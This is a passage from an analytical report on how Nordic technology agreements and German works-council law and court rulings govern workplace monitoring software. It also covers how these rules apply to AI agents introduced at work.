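Sweden relied more on general bargaining law. Under the Co-Determination Act of 1976, an employer with a collective agreement must start negotiations before a major change to the business or to union members' working conditions, so the union does not have to discover the plan first. On other matters the union may demand negotiations, and the employer must normally wait until they are over before acting. If local talks fail, the union can ask for national talks, and the employer generally has to wait for those too. An employer may act sooner only for special reasons. One that decides before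 negotiating can owe the union damages, which makes the duty easier to enforce than a promise to inform.

The Act lets a union veto contracting out in some circumstances, if the arrangement would probably break the law or a collective agreement, or conflict with accepted practice in the industry. Buying a software licence would not normally count as contracting out. So a Swedish union can only delay a monitoring program by negotiating, though sometimes for long enough to get changes.

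Denmark's main union and employer confederations signed a technology agreement in 1981 to supplement their agreement on cooperation in companies. Its rules are now part of the general Cooperation Agreement. Companies with at least 35 employees can have a cooperation committee with equal numbers of management and employee representatives. Before introducing new technology on a large scale, management has to give this committee an assessment of its technical, financial, staffing, training and environmental consequences. The committee can discuss the plan but cannot forbid it.

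A separate Danish agreement on control measures, in its present form since 2006, is more specific. Control measures must have an operational reason and a sensible purpose, must not offend employees' dignity, and must be reasonably proportionate to their aim. The employer must tell employees about a new measure at least six weeks before it starts. If advance notice would defeat the purpose, or if compelling operational reasons make it impossible, the employer must tell them as soon as it can after the measure starts and explain why it gave no advance notice.

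Six weeks is a short time in which to understand a large system, but a fixed period is better than "as early as possible" because a union can prove that the employer was late without arguing about when the plan became definite. The exception for measures that would fail if employees were told in advance is reasonable for a suspected theft. It would be much harder to justify for a permanent analysis tool, which works the same way whether or not employees know about it.

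### Influence before the purchase

Norwegian shop stewards have their best opportunity before the company chooses a system, when a trained steward with access to the documents can still argue for a different product or a different way of organising the work. A German works council can exert the most pressure later, when the employer needs its signature to switch the system on, though it may know less about the software by then. Ideally, employees would have both early, informed involvement and a veto, so that they know what to ask for and the employer cannot ignore them.

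The Norwegian approach also suited the systems of the 1970s better than today's. Viking-Askim was introducing a system to control its own tyre production, and its employees could expect to influence how it worked. A company that rents standard software from a multinational supplier has little to design apart from the settings. The wording of the agreement seems to reflect this change. The 1982 text aims to involve employees in developing, introducing and using systems. In the 2022–2025 version, LO and NHO add that before the final decision the parties should discuss how employees can help develop the technology "and/or" take part in choosing it. For most office software, taking part in the choice is the realistic option, and the agreement says only that the parties "should" discuss it, which is weaker than "must".

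When a corporate group buys one program for all its subsidiaries, a local steward has the right to talk to a local manager who did not choose it. In the 2025 negotiations over the basic agreement, LO and NHO accepted that union representatives need to meet management at the level where it makes the decisions. They set up a committee on cooperation within corporate groups, with a deadline at the end of 2026.

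### How much the unions used the agreements

In November 1980 Nygaard told a seminar in Christchurch, New Zealand, that agreements on new technology covered ninety per cent of Norwegian workplaces (Press, *Agreements on new technology 'still few'*, 1980). A local union official at the same seminar complained that New Zealand had hardly any, because employers saw the introduction of technology as a matter for management alone. Ninety per cent is an impressive reach, but Nygaard was hardly a neutral judge, and his figure probably includes many workplaces that the national agreements covered automatically. It therefore does not show how many had elected a data shop steward or negotiated anything of their own.

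After the metalworkers' project, the union for commercial and office employees ran a similar one from 1976 to 1978, and the chemical workers ran one from 1977 to 1979. Researchers and unions in Sweden and Denmark followed with their own projects. Some of these moved from studying employers' systems to designing alternatives. In the UTOPIA project, which began in 1981, Nordic graphic workers tried out mock-ups of page make-up equipment before anyone had built it.

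Researchers soon disputed whether any of this had changed ordinary workplaces. In 1994 Philip Kraft and Jørgen Bansler argued in the *Scandinavian Journal of Information Systems* that the approach had had little effect on them, despite its fame abroad. Morten Kyng, a Danish computer scientist who had worked on several of the projects, rejected their account in the same journal. Kyng has a fair case if one looks beyond the local agreements. The duty to involve employees in design became Norwegian law, and designers in many countries began working with future users, often calling this participatory design. Elgsaas and Hegna also note that Norway introduced computers in the 1970s and 1980s largely without conflict, and they give the unions and section 12 much of the credit. But the lack of conflict could have several causes, including that the employees' side rarely pressed its rights.

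The post of data shop steward seems to have faded in practice, although it remains in the national agreements. It is optional, so it disappears from a workplace whenever nobody wants it, and the agreements do not require anyone to count the holders. *Algorithmic Governance and Co-determination in Norway* (Kuldova and Rudningen, 2024) reports that union representatives in finance and news media often do not know which systems their employer runs. A data shop steward who used the right to see all documentation would know which systems were in use.

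LO and Virke's *Protokoll* (2026) offers another hint about how much these agreements are used. Virke is an employers' organisation, strong in commerce and services, whose technology agreement with LO is almost identical to the one between LO and NHO. The 2022 negotiations left the two sides unsure whether all their supplementary agreements were still relevant, so they appointed a joint committee to look into whether companies used them and whether disputes had arisen. The committee found the phrase "computer-based systems" rather old-fashioned but saw no sign that it caused problems. That could mean that the agreement works smoothly or that nobody consults it. The revised text includes one paragraph about training courses twice, the first time in a place where "such training" refers to nothing, which suggests that few people had been reading it closely.

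### AI in the agreements of 2025 and 2026

The Norwegian basic agreements expired at the end of 2025, so the confederations renegotiated them just as companies were starting to use AI agents, but they changed very little. LO and NHO's *Protokoll fra forhandlingene om revisjon av Hovedavtalen LO-NHO* (2025), which sets the terms for 2026 to 2029, leaves the technology agreement unchanged and does not mention AI. The two sides appointed a committee to modernize the language of the whole basic agreement and make it easier to understand, with proposals due at the next revision.

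In January 2026, LO and Virke replaced "computer-based systems" with "digital solutions" in their agreement and recorded that this did not change the substance. Under either term, the agreement covers AI agents that plan or carry out work. It also keeps the two-sentence purpose clause and the data shop steward. The parties' joint committee had described the growing use of AI as worth following and thought they might need to meet about it before the new agreement expires at the end of 2029. Under a new general rule in the same protocol, shop stewards who want an outside adviser must inform management and may ask the company to pay all or part of the cost. The older rule still applies to technology, where shop stewards need management's agreement to consult an expert but can expect the company to pay.

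Other unions have kept comparable rules. Virke signed its *Hovedavtale/Parallellavtale 2026-2029* (2026) in identical terms with many unions, including those for doctors, librarians and architects. The agreement has sections on computer-based systems and on control measures. NITO and NHO's *The main agreement NITO*, for engineers and technologists, has separate chapters on monitoring and on technology. These agreements cover many professionals outside LO who are now likely to work alongside AI agents.

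Spekter, the employers' association to which Norway's public hospitals belong, has gone a little further. In Spekter and LO's *Protokoll* (2026), from late January, the two sides ask an existing joint committee to write a note on how local cooperation under the basic agreement can be used when an employer introduces and uses digital solutions, including AI. The note is guidance on existing rights and adds no new ones. Its usefulness will depend on how concrete it is. A shop steward at a hospital would benefit far more from a list of questions to ask about an AI agent, such as which patient and staff systems it can open, than from another reminder that cooperation is important.

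According to Tidsskrift for Den norske legeforening (2026), the journal of the Norwegian Medical Association, Spekter's agreement with Akademikerne, a confederation of unions for graduates, interprets "discussion" (*drøfting*) as a mutual exchange of information and views that examines the matter before the employer decides. The parties say this interpretation is not new. It confirms that the employer makes the decision, but representatives can use it to object when a company announces an AI tool it has already bought and calls the announcement a discussion.

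Spekter and LO also agree that companies should, where relevant, regularly review the combined effect of all their control measures. The basic agreement now also refers to chapter 9 of the Working Environment Act. German works agreements mostly cover one system at a time, and a works council can accept ten moderate ones without reviewing their overall effect. An AI agent with access to all ten systems can combine their records in a single task, so reviewing the systems together is likely to find risks that ten separate agreements miss. The Spekter–LO provision is only a recommendation, though, and it leaves each workplace to work out how to measure the overall effect.

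## German rulings on when consent is needed and what an agreement may allow

A German works council, unlike a Norwegian union, can argue that the employer needs its consent. German courts therefore have to decide when consent is required, which works council must give it and what an agreement may contain. Most of the important rulings come from the Federal Labour Court, and several go against the works council.

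### One installation, one negotiation

In the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Technische Überwachungseinrichtung* (2022), an employer that supplied a chain of shops wanted to use Office 365 at all its sites. It planned a single "tenant", meaning one customer account for the whole company, with central administration and one cloud store for all the data. The central works council agreed to this in April 2019. The works council at a distribution centre with about 2,000 employees argued that it should have negotiated for its own site, or at least for modules such as Teams and Planner, since the company could set up some of them differently at each site, but three courts ruled against it.

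All parties accepted that the package can monitor employees, so they disputed only who held the veto. The central works council holds it only if there is a compelling need for a common rule across several sites, and the employer's wish for uniformity or lower costs does not count as one.

The court found a compelling need for a central agreement because the monitoring is central. The central administrator can see when any user at any site is or was online and can open all user data from the desktop applications. The company cannot technically limit the usage reports, analyses and event logs to particular people or groups. The court also refused to treat individual modules separately, so the central works council has to settle the whole matter, including any local peculiarities.

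A local works council that wants a shorter deletion period than the other local councils therefore has to persuade the central works council to negotiate for it. But the finding about the administrator probably matters more for the content of agreements. Access settings can enforce a clause that stops team leaders from opening usage reports, while a limit on the administrator works only if the administrator follows it. An agreement on such a package needs separate rules for administrators, such as requiring two people for any search of an individual's data. The finding dates from 2021, so a works council should check what the current version of the software allows.

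ADVANT Beiten's *Competence of the General Works Council* (2022) concludes that employers can influence which body they negotiate with through how they arrange administration rights and storage. An employer with one stubborn local works council thus has a reason to prefer a central installation. The software in the headset case was also managed centrally, by an IT department in Dublin, according to GÖRG (2024). Central negotiation does not necessarily hurt employees, because a central works council can hold up the software for the entire company. But if it signs a weak agreement, no local works council can improve it.

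### ChatGPT on private accounts

On 16 January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court decided a case in which the employer could see very little of its employees' use of AI tools. A global manufacturer of medical technology allowed its staff to use ChatGPT and similar tools for work and published guidelines on its intranet. Use was voluntary, and employees used private accounts at their own expense (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024). The works council asked for a temporary injunction to stop employees from using the tools and the employer from publishing the guidelines.

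The court refused because, according to Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024), the works council has no veto if the employer provides no AI system of its own and only sets rules for the optional use of private accounts. Keßenich explains in *First Judgement on the Rights of Works Councils* that this use put employees under no pressure from surveillance. The court also rejected a veto based on the works council's rights over workplace conduct and health protection, according to *Does permitting the use of AI in employment call the works council*, on the blog Employment Law Worldview.

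This ruling fits the 1975 test, under which a device only has to be suitable for monitoring. A chatbot's provider may store everything an employee types, but an employer who cannot open the account cannot use the chatbot to monitor anyone. Still, the ruling came from one court of first instance in urgent proceedings, and other courts need not follow it.

The result is also slightly odd, because the employees escape supervision but have no agreement on what they may paste into the chatbot or how long anyone keeps it, and the employer alone writes the guidelines. Consent is needed when the employer buys company accounts and someone at the company can see who used them and when. Using an AI agent inside company systems will nearly always require consent, because the agent needs log-ins that the company issues, and those systems record what it does.

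### What an agreement may permit

In the 1986 case on telephone logging, the Federal Labour Court also held that a works agreement, or an award that replaces one, is a legal rule that can permit the processing of personal data. An agreement could give employees less protection than the Federal Data Protection Act of the time, provided it respected the constitution, mandatory law and the general principles of employment law.

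This made signing an agreement riskier for a works council than it looked. If the agreement let the employer log calls, the works council had both dropped its own objection and supplied the legal permission to log every employee's calls, including those of employees who disagreed. The law firm CMS points out in *EuGH* that, since the EU Court of Justice's Workday ruling of December 2024, an agreement cannot legalise processing that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, forbids.

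It is less clear whether an agreement can still be the legal basis for processing that does meet the GDPR's standards. In *Datenschutz und Betriebsverfassung*, a talk at a Hans Böckler Foundation forum, the employment lawyer Schmidt (2026) notes that the Federal Labour Court has not yet decided this. Schmidt believes an agreement can be the basis, because the GDPR allows processing that the employer needs to carry out a legal obligation. That argument seems stronger for a clause that requires the employer to record something, such as working hours, than for one that only permits it, and an employer would be unwise to rely on a permissive clause alone.

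Clauses that restrict the employer do not have this problem. For example, an employer needs no legal basis to refrain from comparing clerks.

### A careful award that was still void

In the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Technische Überwachungseinrichtung* (2017), an insurer with 38 claims offices wanted to measure the workload of its clerks, and said that some offices were more productive than others. In June 2012 a conciliation committee approved a "workload statistic" (*Belastungsstatistik*). The award contained almost every protection that works councils usually ask for:

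- **Purpose:** the statistic served to find and correct imbalances in workload and productivity, and the insurer could record the data only to produce the permitted reports.
- **Closed list:** an annex named all permitted reports, and the award ruled out any others on identifiable people.
- **Threshold:** a clerk's figure appeared only if it differed from the group average by a set percentage, which for most figures was 10 or 20 per cent.
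- **Access:** only the group leader saw figures for named clerks, and each clerk could see their own report at the same time. A technical block kept higher managers out.
- **Time limit:** managers could open weekly and four-weekly reports for 12 weeks and half-yearly reports for 26 weeks. The system then blocked access, and managers had to destroy any printouts within the same periods.

Under the award, an unusual figure also did not by itself count against the clerk. The central works council still challenged the award, losing in two courts before winning in the third.

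The Federal Labour Court objected to the monitoring itself, despite these protections. The system measured nearly everything a clerk did, including the number of cases handled, the average length of calls, the time spent on follow-up work after each call and how often the system logged a clerk off after a call rang unanswered. The court held that permanently recording, storing and evaluating individual steps of work over the whole of working time seriously infringes employees' personality rights, and that the insurer's interests did not outweigh this infringement. Since the recording and storage were part of the infringement, limits on who could read the reports did not make the award valid.

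The threshold also protected clerks less than it might seem. A group leader could open a clerk's report as soon as one of six main figures crossed its limit. If a clerk had a one-in-five chance of crossing each limit in a given period, and the six figures varied independently, the chance of crossing at least one would be 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74 per cent. In practice the figures would partly move together, which lowers the chance, but a rule meant for exceptional cases could easily open the reports of much of the group.

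The ruling limits what a works council can agree to. It seems to allow lighter measurement, such as a few figures recorded for a short period or totals for a whole group, because the court stressed that the insurer's system was permanent and covered the essential part of the clerks' work. Employers and works councils still have to negotiate where lighter measurement ends. If software times every step of a job, the works council's consent may not be enough.

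### When the law has already decided

A conciliation committee can also go too far in limiting the employer. The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Mitbestimmung* (2012) concerned a Berlin casino that was legally required to film its games continuously and store the recordings. Berlin's casino law listed the permitted uses: running the games properly, calculating the casino's gaming revenue correctly, preventing and solving crimes, and settling disputes with guests.

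The committee's award of September 2010 was stricter. The casino could view stored recordings without first informing the works council only if it needed to match a bet to a guest, check a payout after a guest complained or establish a guest's identity. For any other purpose, it needed an urgent suspicion of a crime and had to notify the works council in writing. The same conditions applied to watching live footage, and the works council could send a member to watch too.

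The court declared the award void. Section 87 gives the works council a veto only where no statute or collective agreement already governs the matter. A binding official order on the matter, such as a condition in the casino's licence, also rules out the veto. The law let the casino use the footage for the listed purposes without any suspicion, so the committee had no power to make suspicion a condition.

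But the court also said that if a legal rule leaves the employer any choice, the works council has a say in that choice. Its veto still covered viewing the footage for purposes not on the statutory list. Checking employees' performance was not on the list, so the casino could not use these recordings for that purpose in any case. An evaluation ban would have complied with the law, but the extra hurdles for investigating a disputed bet did not. An agreement also cannot require the employer to delete records before a legal retention period ends.

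### Can a works council insist on data protection clauses?

In the insurer's case, the central works council also complained that the award contained no health protection measures. The Federal Labour Court replied that the committee could not include any, because it may impose rules only on matters where the works council has co-determination, and the conditions for co-determination on health protection were not met. On 5 December 2024 the Hesse Regional Labour Court applied similar reasoning to data protection.

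The dispute concerned "HCM – People Engine", a system for managing employees' master data. The conciliation committee's award regulated the software's functions and the conditions for monitoring employees through log data. According to Simmons & Simmons' *No Enforceable Co-Determination Right in Data Protection Law* (2025), the works council challenged the award because it lacked a full set of data protection rules and dealt inadequately with processing in the United States. The regional court upheld the award, holding that data protection as such is not subject to co-determination because the GDPR already regulates it. Employer and works council may agree on more specific rules, but neither can force them on the other.

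GÖRG's *No mandatory co-determination in relation to data protection* (2025) welcomes the ruling as a way to shorten negotiations over software. CMS goes further and argues that the works council's veto over monitoring software does not cover data protection. Schmidt calls the employers' slogan "no co-determination on data protection" wrong, arguing that works councils and employers cannot regulate monitoring without making specific rules about personal data, which the GDPR also provides for.

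The two sides disagree less about particular clauses than about the slogan. GÖRG, which takes the employer's side, and Schmidt each list what the veto over monitoring covers:

| Clause | GÖRG | Schmidt |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes of the system | Covered | Covered |
| Access rights | Covered | Covered |
| Monitoring and reports on individuals | Covered | Covered |
| Which personal data the system processes | Not mentioned | Covered |
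| Links to other systems | Covered | Not mentioned |
| Deletion period | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Ban on using data as evidence in court | Not covered | Not mentioned |

Purpose binding therefore looks legally safe. A works council can refuse software that has no list of purposes, and a committee can impose such a list. The same goes for closed lists of reports and for evaluation bans, because they directly limit the monitoring that triggers the veto.

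Deletion periods are a harder case because an employer can argue that the GDPR already requires it to erase personal data it no longer needs, which leaves nothing to negotiate. There are two good replies. First, the GDPR also requires purpose limitation, yet GÖRG accepts that purposes belong in the agreement, and it would be strange if the GDPR displaced clauses on deletion but not clauses on purpose. Second, under the test in the casino case, the works council has a say wherever the law leaves the employer a choice. The GDPR sets no number of days for keeping a log file, so an employer that must decide between 30 and 90 days has a choice.

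A works council also has a good factual argument that the deletion period belongs to the "use" of a monitoring device, because it determines how much monitoring the system allows. A manager who can see only the last month of log entries cannot use them to compare an employee's performance over a year. The insurer's committee evidently thought it could set time limits, but the court struck down its award for other reasons and did not need to endorse the limits.

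Careful drafting can reduce the risk. An employer that relies on the Hesse ruling can most easily challenge a chapter headed "data protection" that repeats the GDPR and adds a general deletion plan. It is safer to put the deletion period in the rules on monitoring and apply it to the data that show behaviour or performance. A works council can add, as the insurer's award did, that the system must block access to reports after a fixed number of weeks. This rule is plainly about monitoring, and it stops managers from using the data even if the data are still stored. As long as the Hesse reasoning stands, a works council can probably get rules on transfers to the United States only if the employer agrees to them voluntarily.

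It is uncertain how long the ruling will stand. In September 2025 Simmons & Simmons left open whether other regional courts would follow it. GÖRG writes that the court dismissed the works council's "request to appeal the decision", which could mean that it refused leave for a further appeal or that the works council lost its existing appeal. There is no public sign of a case at the Federal Labour Court, so that court may not rule on deletion periods until another dispute reaches it.

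### A signature without a resolution

A works council can also lose an agreement if it has no record of voting for it. The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Betriebsvereinbarung* (2026) is a pension case, but its rule applies to software agreements too. In April 2007 a works council approved the "concept" of a new company pension scheme. In June it found that the draft agreement still needed improvement, and the employer accepted only some of its changes. The chair later signed the agreement, but nobody could show that the works council had voted for it.

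An employee who had been promised a better pension in 1980 successfully challenged the agreement. The works council acts by resolution, and its chair can only communicate what it has resolved. Because an agreement binds every employee directly, the court held that neither the chair's apparent authority nor the works council's silence can replace a resolution. The law firm Loschelder stresses in *BAG* (2026) that the company's applying the agreement for about 15 years did not make it valid either. For the years after the change, the employee's company pension will be about €422 a month, instead of the roughly €175 expected under the void agreement.

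Osborne Clarke's *Works council agreements in Germany need a valid resolution* (2026) advises employers that they must be able to prove the works council's resolution. The advice is sound in practice, because a court treats the agreement as void if serious doubts about the resolution remain after it investigates. Strictly speaking, though, neither side carries the burden of proof. The court investigates the question itself, but only if the parties' submissions point to a concrete problem. It is not enough for one side to say that it does not know whether the works council voted.

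The works council can repair the defect with a later resolution, which takes effect from the date of the signature. The employer can also protect itself by promptly asking for the relevant part of the minutes.

A void software agreement harms both sides. The employer has been running a monitoring system without the works council's consent, and the council can demand that the monitoring stop. Employees lose the agreement's purpose clause, deletion period and ban on evaluation. If the works council never voted on the agreement, an employer could try to use that to escape a strict limit, and an employee could try to use it to challenge monitoring that the agreement allows. If the council refuses to approve the text afterwards, the two sides have to start again.

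Agreements that rely on annexes are especially at risk, because the list of modules or reports changes often and the chair may approve a new version by email. The court's reasoning suggests that the works council has to vote on changes to any annex that is part of the agreement. A vendor's update also does not become part of the agreement just because nobody on the works council objected. The employer and the works council would do better to settle in advance which changes need a vote, as the chemical company did for MyHR, and to keep the minutes with the annexes.

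### Why the time before the launch matters

Court rulings come too late to shape most software. The insurer's central works council filed its challenge in July 2012 and won in April 2017. In the Microsoft 365 case, almost three years passed between the central works council's consent and the final decision about who should have given it. By then a company may have replaced the system or reorganized work around it.

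The works council's veto takes effect earlier, during negotiations, when delay costs the employer money. The 2017 ruling strengthens the council's position in these talks, because an employer that insists on measuring every step risks winning in the committee and losing in court years later. The same risk gives the committee's chair a reason to approve less monitoring.

The works council loses most of this leverage when it signs. It can still go to court over a breach, but it can no longer delay the launch, so it should get the settings it cares about into the agreement and test them before it votes. A promise to decide on deletion or access later protects employees much less once the software is running.

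## Rulings on what happens when an agreement is broken

Once the software is running, employees depend on the employer to keep to the agreement, and on the courts if it doesn't. German courts will order an employer to stop breaking an agreement, but they do much less for an employee after the employer has used the data.

### What the works council and the employee can ask for

Section 77 of the Works Constitution Act obliges the employer to carry out works agreements. If the employer doesn't, the works council can ask the labour court to order it to follow the agreement and stop anything that contradicts the agreement. For example, if an agreement forbids exports from a personnel system and a department head exports the data anyway, the council can demand an end to the exports without proving that they harmed anyone. The council cannot use this claim to collect money or other benefits that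 the agreement gives to individual employees, who have to sue for these themselves.

The works council can also act against software that the employer uses without any agreement. Since a ruling of 3 May 1994, the Federal Labour Court has let works councils demand that an employer stop a measure taken without the consent that section 87 requires. Before that, they could do so only for a gross breach. In urgent cases a labour court can issue a temporary order while the main dispute continues. If the employer ignores an order, the court can fine it up to €10,000 for each breach. That is a small sum for a large company, but the fines can add up and few employers want to defy a court openly.

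Employees can claim compensation themselves under Article 82 of the GDPR, which covers both financial and non-financial damage caused by an infringement of the regulation. They must show that the employer broke data protection law, so a breach of the works agreement alone is not enough.

An employee fighting a dismissal can also ask the labour court to disregard data that the employer obtained or used improperly. German lawyers call a ban on using such evidence a *Verwertungsverbot*. The ban can decide the case, because the employer may be unable to prove its grounds for dismissal without the data.

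### An overtime shift at a foundry

The most important ruling on this last remedy is the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Offene Videoüberwachung* (2023). A team spokesman in a foundry had signed up for an overtime shift on Saturday, 2 June 2018. Both sides agreed that he entered the site through Gate 5 before the shift and that the electronic attendance system registered his badge. After an anonymous tip, the employer checked recordings from a camera at the gate, which it said showed him leaving again before the shift began. In October 2019 it dismissed him without notice and, as a fallback, with notice to the end of the year. He sued, saying he had worked the shift.

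He won in two courts. The Regional Labour Court of Lower Saxony relied partly on a works agreement of 17 October 2007, under which "no evaluation of data relating to individuals takes place" ("keine personenbezogene Auswertung von Daten erfolgt"). This clause covered the attendance system, not the camera. The court held that the employer had led its staff to expect privacy. It also held that the agreement gave employees rights of their own, so it would not matter if the works council had later approved a check of the badge readers.

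The regional court treated storage times similarly. It reasoned that if an employer announces that it will keep camera recordings for 96 hours, employees may expect it not to look at anything older.

On 29 June 2023 the Federal Labour Court overturned the ruling on the dismissals. It reasoned that the GDPR also applies to a labour court when it hears evidence containing personal data. The GDPR normally requires the erasure of unlawfully processed data, but it makes an exception for data needed to pursue or defend legal claims. A court may therefore use evidence that the employer collected unlawfully, and must disregard it only if the employee's fundamental rights leave no alternative.

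Courts usually do not exclude evidence of an intentional breach of duty if the employer monitored openly. In this case the camera was plainly visible and marked by a pictogram, and the court reasoned that an employee who cheats in full view of a camera has made a free choice. It put this as a pun, "Datenschutz ist kein Tatenschutz", meaning roughly that data protection does not protect misdeeds. The court would consider excluding evidence if the open monitoring were itself a serious violation, such as cameras in toilets or changing rooms, or constant filming with nowhere to retreat. Here the camera filmed people briefly as they passed through a gate.

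The court doubted that the two sides had meant the clause in the 2007 agreement to protect deliberate cheats, since the Act obliges them to work together for the good of the workplace. But it held that the clause could not help the employee even if they had. An employer and works council have no power to ban evidence that the code of civil procedure allows, or to stop the employer from describing events at work in a lawsuit against an employee. Only the legislature can decide how courts take evidence. The court added that nobody can waive in advance the right to dismiss for a serious cause, or make that right much harder to use, as a ban on the most reliable evidence would.

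The court also suspected that such a ban on evidence would conflict with the GDPR, which weighs interests case by case. This argument is weaker because the court asked whether the ban would safeguard the interests of "the employers concerned" under Article 88, but that article requires safeguards for the data subject, here the employee.

In the lead case, the passage on the 2007 agreement was only guidance for the rehearing, since the employer's main evidence came from the camera. The clause mattered more in a parallel case that the Bundesarbeitsgericht decided the same day. The employer accused another foundry worker of also holding a colleague's badge to the reader to make the colleague seem present. The evidence was attendance-system data that the clause covered, and the court still allowed it.

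The Federal Labour Court sent the cases back to a different chamber of the regional court without finding that anyone had cheated. It told that chamber that the team spokesman would have to state whether he had stayed on the site or left and returned unnoticed. Otherwise the court would treat the employer's account as admitted. The spokesman took the case to the Federal Constitutional Court, which refused on 22 February 2024 to hear it. The refusal left the ruling in force but did not endorse it. The regional court gave its new judgment on 8 August 2024.

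### What the ruling leaves of an evaluation ban

A clause that tells a court to ignore certain data no longer has any effect. The publishing company's Office 365 agreement of 2018 contains such a clause, which says that data used in breach of the agreement may not serve as evidence. A works council that accepted weaker access rules in exchange for such a clause made a bad deal.

Clauses that limit what the employer does outside court are more likely to be upheld. The wholesale company promised to reverse disciplinary measures based on forbidden data, so an employee who receives a warning based on a forbidden report can demand that the warning be withdrawn. The SharePoint agreement, under which such measures have no effect, should also protect employees against warnings and transfers. Neither clause is likely to prevent a dismissal without notice for serious misconduct, because the court does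 not let employers waive their right to such a dismissal in advance.

The court did not decide whether, or how far, an employer can promise a works council not to use what it learns from processing data. Read broadly, this open question could threaten every evaluation ban, but that seems unlikely. The veto under section 87 expressly covers the use of monitoring devices, and a right to negotiate over use would mean little if the employer could not accept limits on it. For now, a works council can still ask a court to order an employer to stop producing forbidden rankings of its staff.

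It is also unclear how far the ruling applies beyond deliberate misconduct. Most employees whom an evaluation ban protects are accused only of working slowly. The court's argument about free choice does not fit them, because people do not choose to be slow the way they choose to skip a shift. But the court also said that the two sides cannot restrict what the employer tells a court, and it did not limit that statement to deliberate misconduct. An employee dismissed for poor performance would do better to argue that the monitoring itself was excessive. The 2017 ruling on the insurer's workload statistic supports this argument if the software measured nearly every step of the work.

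### Deletion periods and purposes after the foundry case

The foundry case also shows that a deletion period achieves little if nobody deletes anything. The employer probably kept the recording for many months before anyone watched it. The Federal Labour Court did not discuss the 96-hour deletion period. It held only that storing the recording for a long time before first viewing it did not seriously violate the employee's rights. The recording could still be used as evidence even if the employer should have erased it long before.

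If the camera system had overwritten its recordings after 96 hours, the employer would have had no pictures of anyone leaving and probably could not have acted on the anonymous tip. A works council that wants a deletion period to protect employees in a later dispute should therefore insist on automatic deletion and ask to see it working. An employer that suspects someone within the 96 hours could still save the relevant recording, which seems a fair exception.

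Purpose binding also gave the employee little protection, partly because nobody had clearly written down what the cameras were for. According to the employee, the employer had told the works council that the cameras let visitors and people with faulty badges ring for security staff, who could then open the gate remotely. The court found this too vague, and nothing showed that it was the cameras' only purpose. The court described their purpose as protecting the employer's legitimate interests and, if necessary, enforcing its claims. This was broad enough that using the recordings in a dismissal case did not change their purpose.

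The court said the result might have been different if the employer had led the man to believe that it would not record and store intentional breaches of duty. An agreement could try to create that belief by stating that the employer may use a camera only to open the gate, not to investigate misconduct. But the court gave the 2007 clause no such effect, so even explicit wording might fail in a case of deliberate fraud.

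### When a court did exclude the evidence

On 27 July 2017 the Federal Labour Court ruled that an employer could not use data it had collected with a keylogger (2 AZR 681/16). The company had told its staff that it would log internet traffic and the use of its systems. It then installed the keylogger on a web developer's work computer, where it recorded every keystroke and regularly took screenshots. When confronted, the developer admitted that he had worked on a computer game and handled some emails for his father's company, but said that he had done little of this and mostly during breaks. The company dismissed him.

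The court refused to use the keylogger data. The company had no fact-based suspicion of a crime or another serious breach of duty when it installed the software. Monitoring the employee this closely without such a suspicion was disproportionate and violated his right to control information about himself. The private use he had admitted did not justify dismissing him without an earlier warning.

The foundry's camera also recorded everyone, whether or not they were suspected of anything, so the lack of suspicion alone cannot explain the different results. The keylogger captured everything the developer typed, including private messages and possibly passwords, whereas the camera filmed people briefly as they passed a gate. The company's general notice about logging did not tell the developer that software was recording every key he pressed, and his misconduct was minor.

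The developer won on the basis of data protection law and his personality right, not a clause in a works agreement, so employees in a workplace without a works council can make the same argument.

The argument may no longer work as it did in 2017. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, and in the foundry case the court expressly left open whether unlawful data processing can still lead to a ban on evidence. It called this questionable but assumed it in the employee's favour. Any employee who relies on the keylogger ruling now has to show that the monitoring was far more intrusive than a camera at a gate.

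### Too much data for a software test

The second major German case concerned a closed list. The claimant, a programmer, had worked for a dental technology company or its predecessor since 1984 and chaired the works council. The facts are in the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Datenverarbeitung im Arbeitsverhältnis* (2022), an order that referred questions to the EU Court of Justice.

The company processed personnel data in SAP. In 2017 the American group that owned it planned to introduce Workday, a cloud system for personnel administration, in all its companies. Between 24 April and 18 May 2017 the company copied employee data from SAP to a SharePoint site on a server in the United States. The group then loaded the data from there into Workday. The company and its works council did not sign an agreement tolerating a trial until 3 July.

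That agreement let the company produce reports only for testing, and barred it from using Workday for appraisals, hiring, dismissals or pay during the trial. It also contained an evaluation ban and prohibited the company from using the data for any measure under employment law, especially in court, unless the works council agreed. An annex listed the data for the trial, which included names, a staff number, entry dates, the place of work and company, and work phone numbers and email addresses.

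The company had sent much more, including the claimant's salary and performance-related pay, home address, date of birth, marital status, social security number and tax number. In April 2017 he started asking what Workday stored about him. The company answered bit by bit, and he went to court in January 2018. By the time the case reached the Federal Labour Court, he was asking only for about €3,000 in compensation for the period from 25 May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply, to the end of March 2019. The lower courts had dismissed his claim.

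German law allowed employers and works councils to base data processing on a works agreement. Before ruling, the Federal Labour Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether judges had to accept the two sides' view of what processing was necessary. *MK v K GmbH*, decided on 19 December 2024, held that they did not. Processing under an agreement must meet the same basic GDPR conditions as any other processing, including necessity, and national courts must be able to review this fully. The EU court accepted that the two sides usually know their workplace well, but held that they may not make compromises for economic or practical reasons that undermine the protection of employees. A national court must disregard any clause that falls short of the GDPR.

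The ruling does not prevent stricter limits. The EU judges said Article 88 lets member states add their own rules, as long as those rules protect employees.

On 8 May 2025 the Federal Labour Court decided the claim itself. According to the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026), an employer may sometimes test software with real personal data if invented data would not be good enough. But where a works agreement contains a complete list of the data to transfer, a court can normally assume that the employer did not need to transfer anything else. The employee therefore did not have to prove in detail that a software test can work without his tax number, because the company had already agreed to a list that left it out.

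The court awarded the employee €200. It counted his loss of control over the data as damage, and even a brief loss can be enough if the employee proves it. The Bundesarbeitsgericht had held in *Datenschutz* (2024) that worry about misuse can also be damage, but that an employee does not prove it merely by claiming to be worried.

The claimant won one fifteenth of the sum he had asked for. Under the order on costs published with the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *8 AZR 209/21*, he had to pay fourteen fifteenths of the costs of both appeals and all the costs at first instance. Unless a union or an insurer paid, the case almost certainly cost him more than he won, and it took over seven years.

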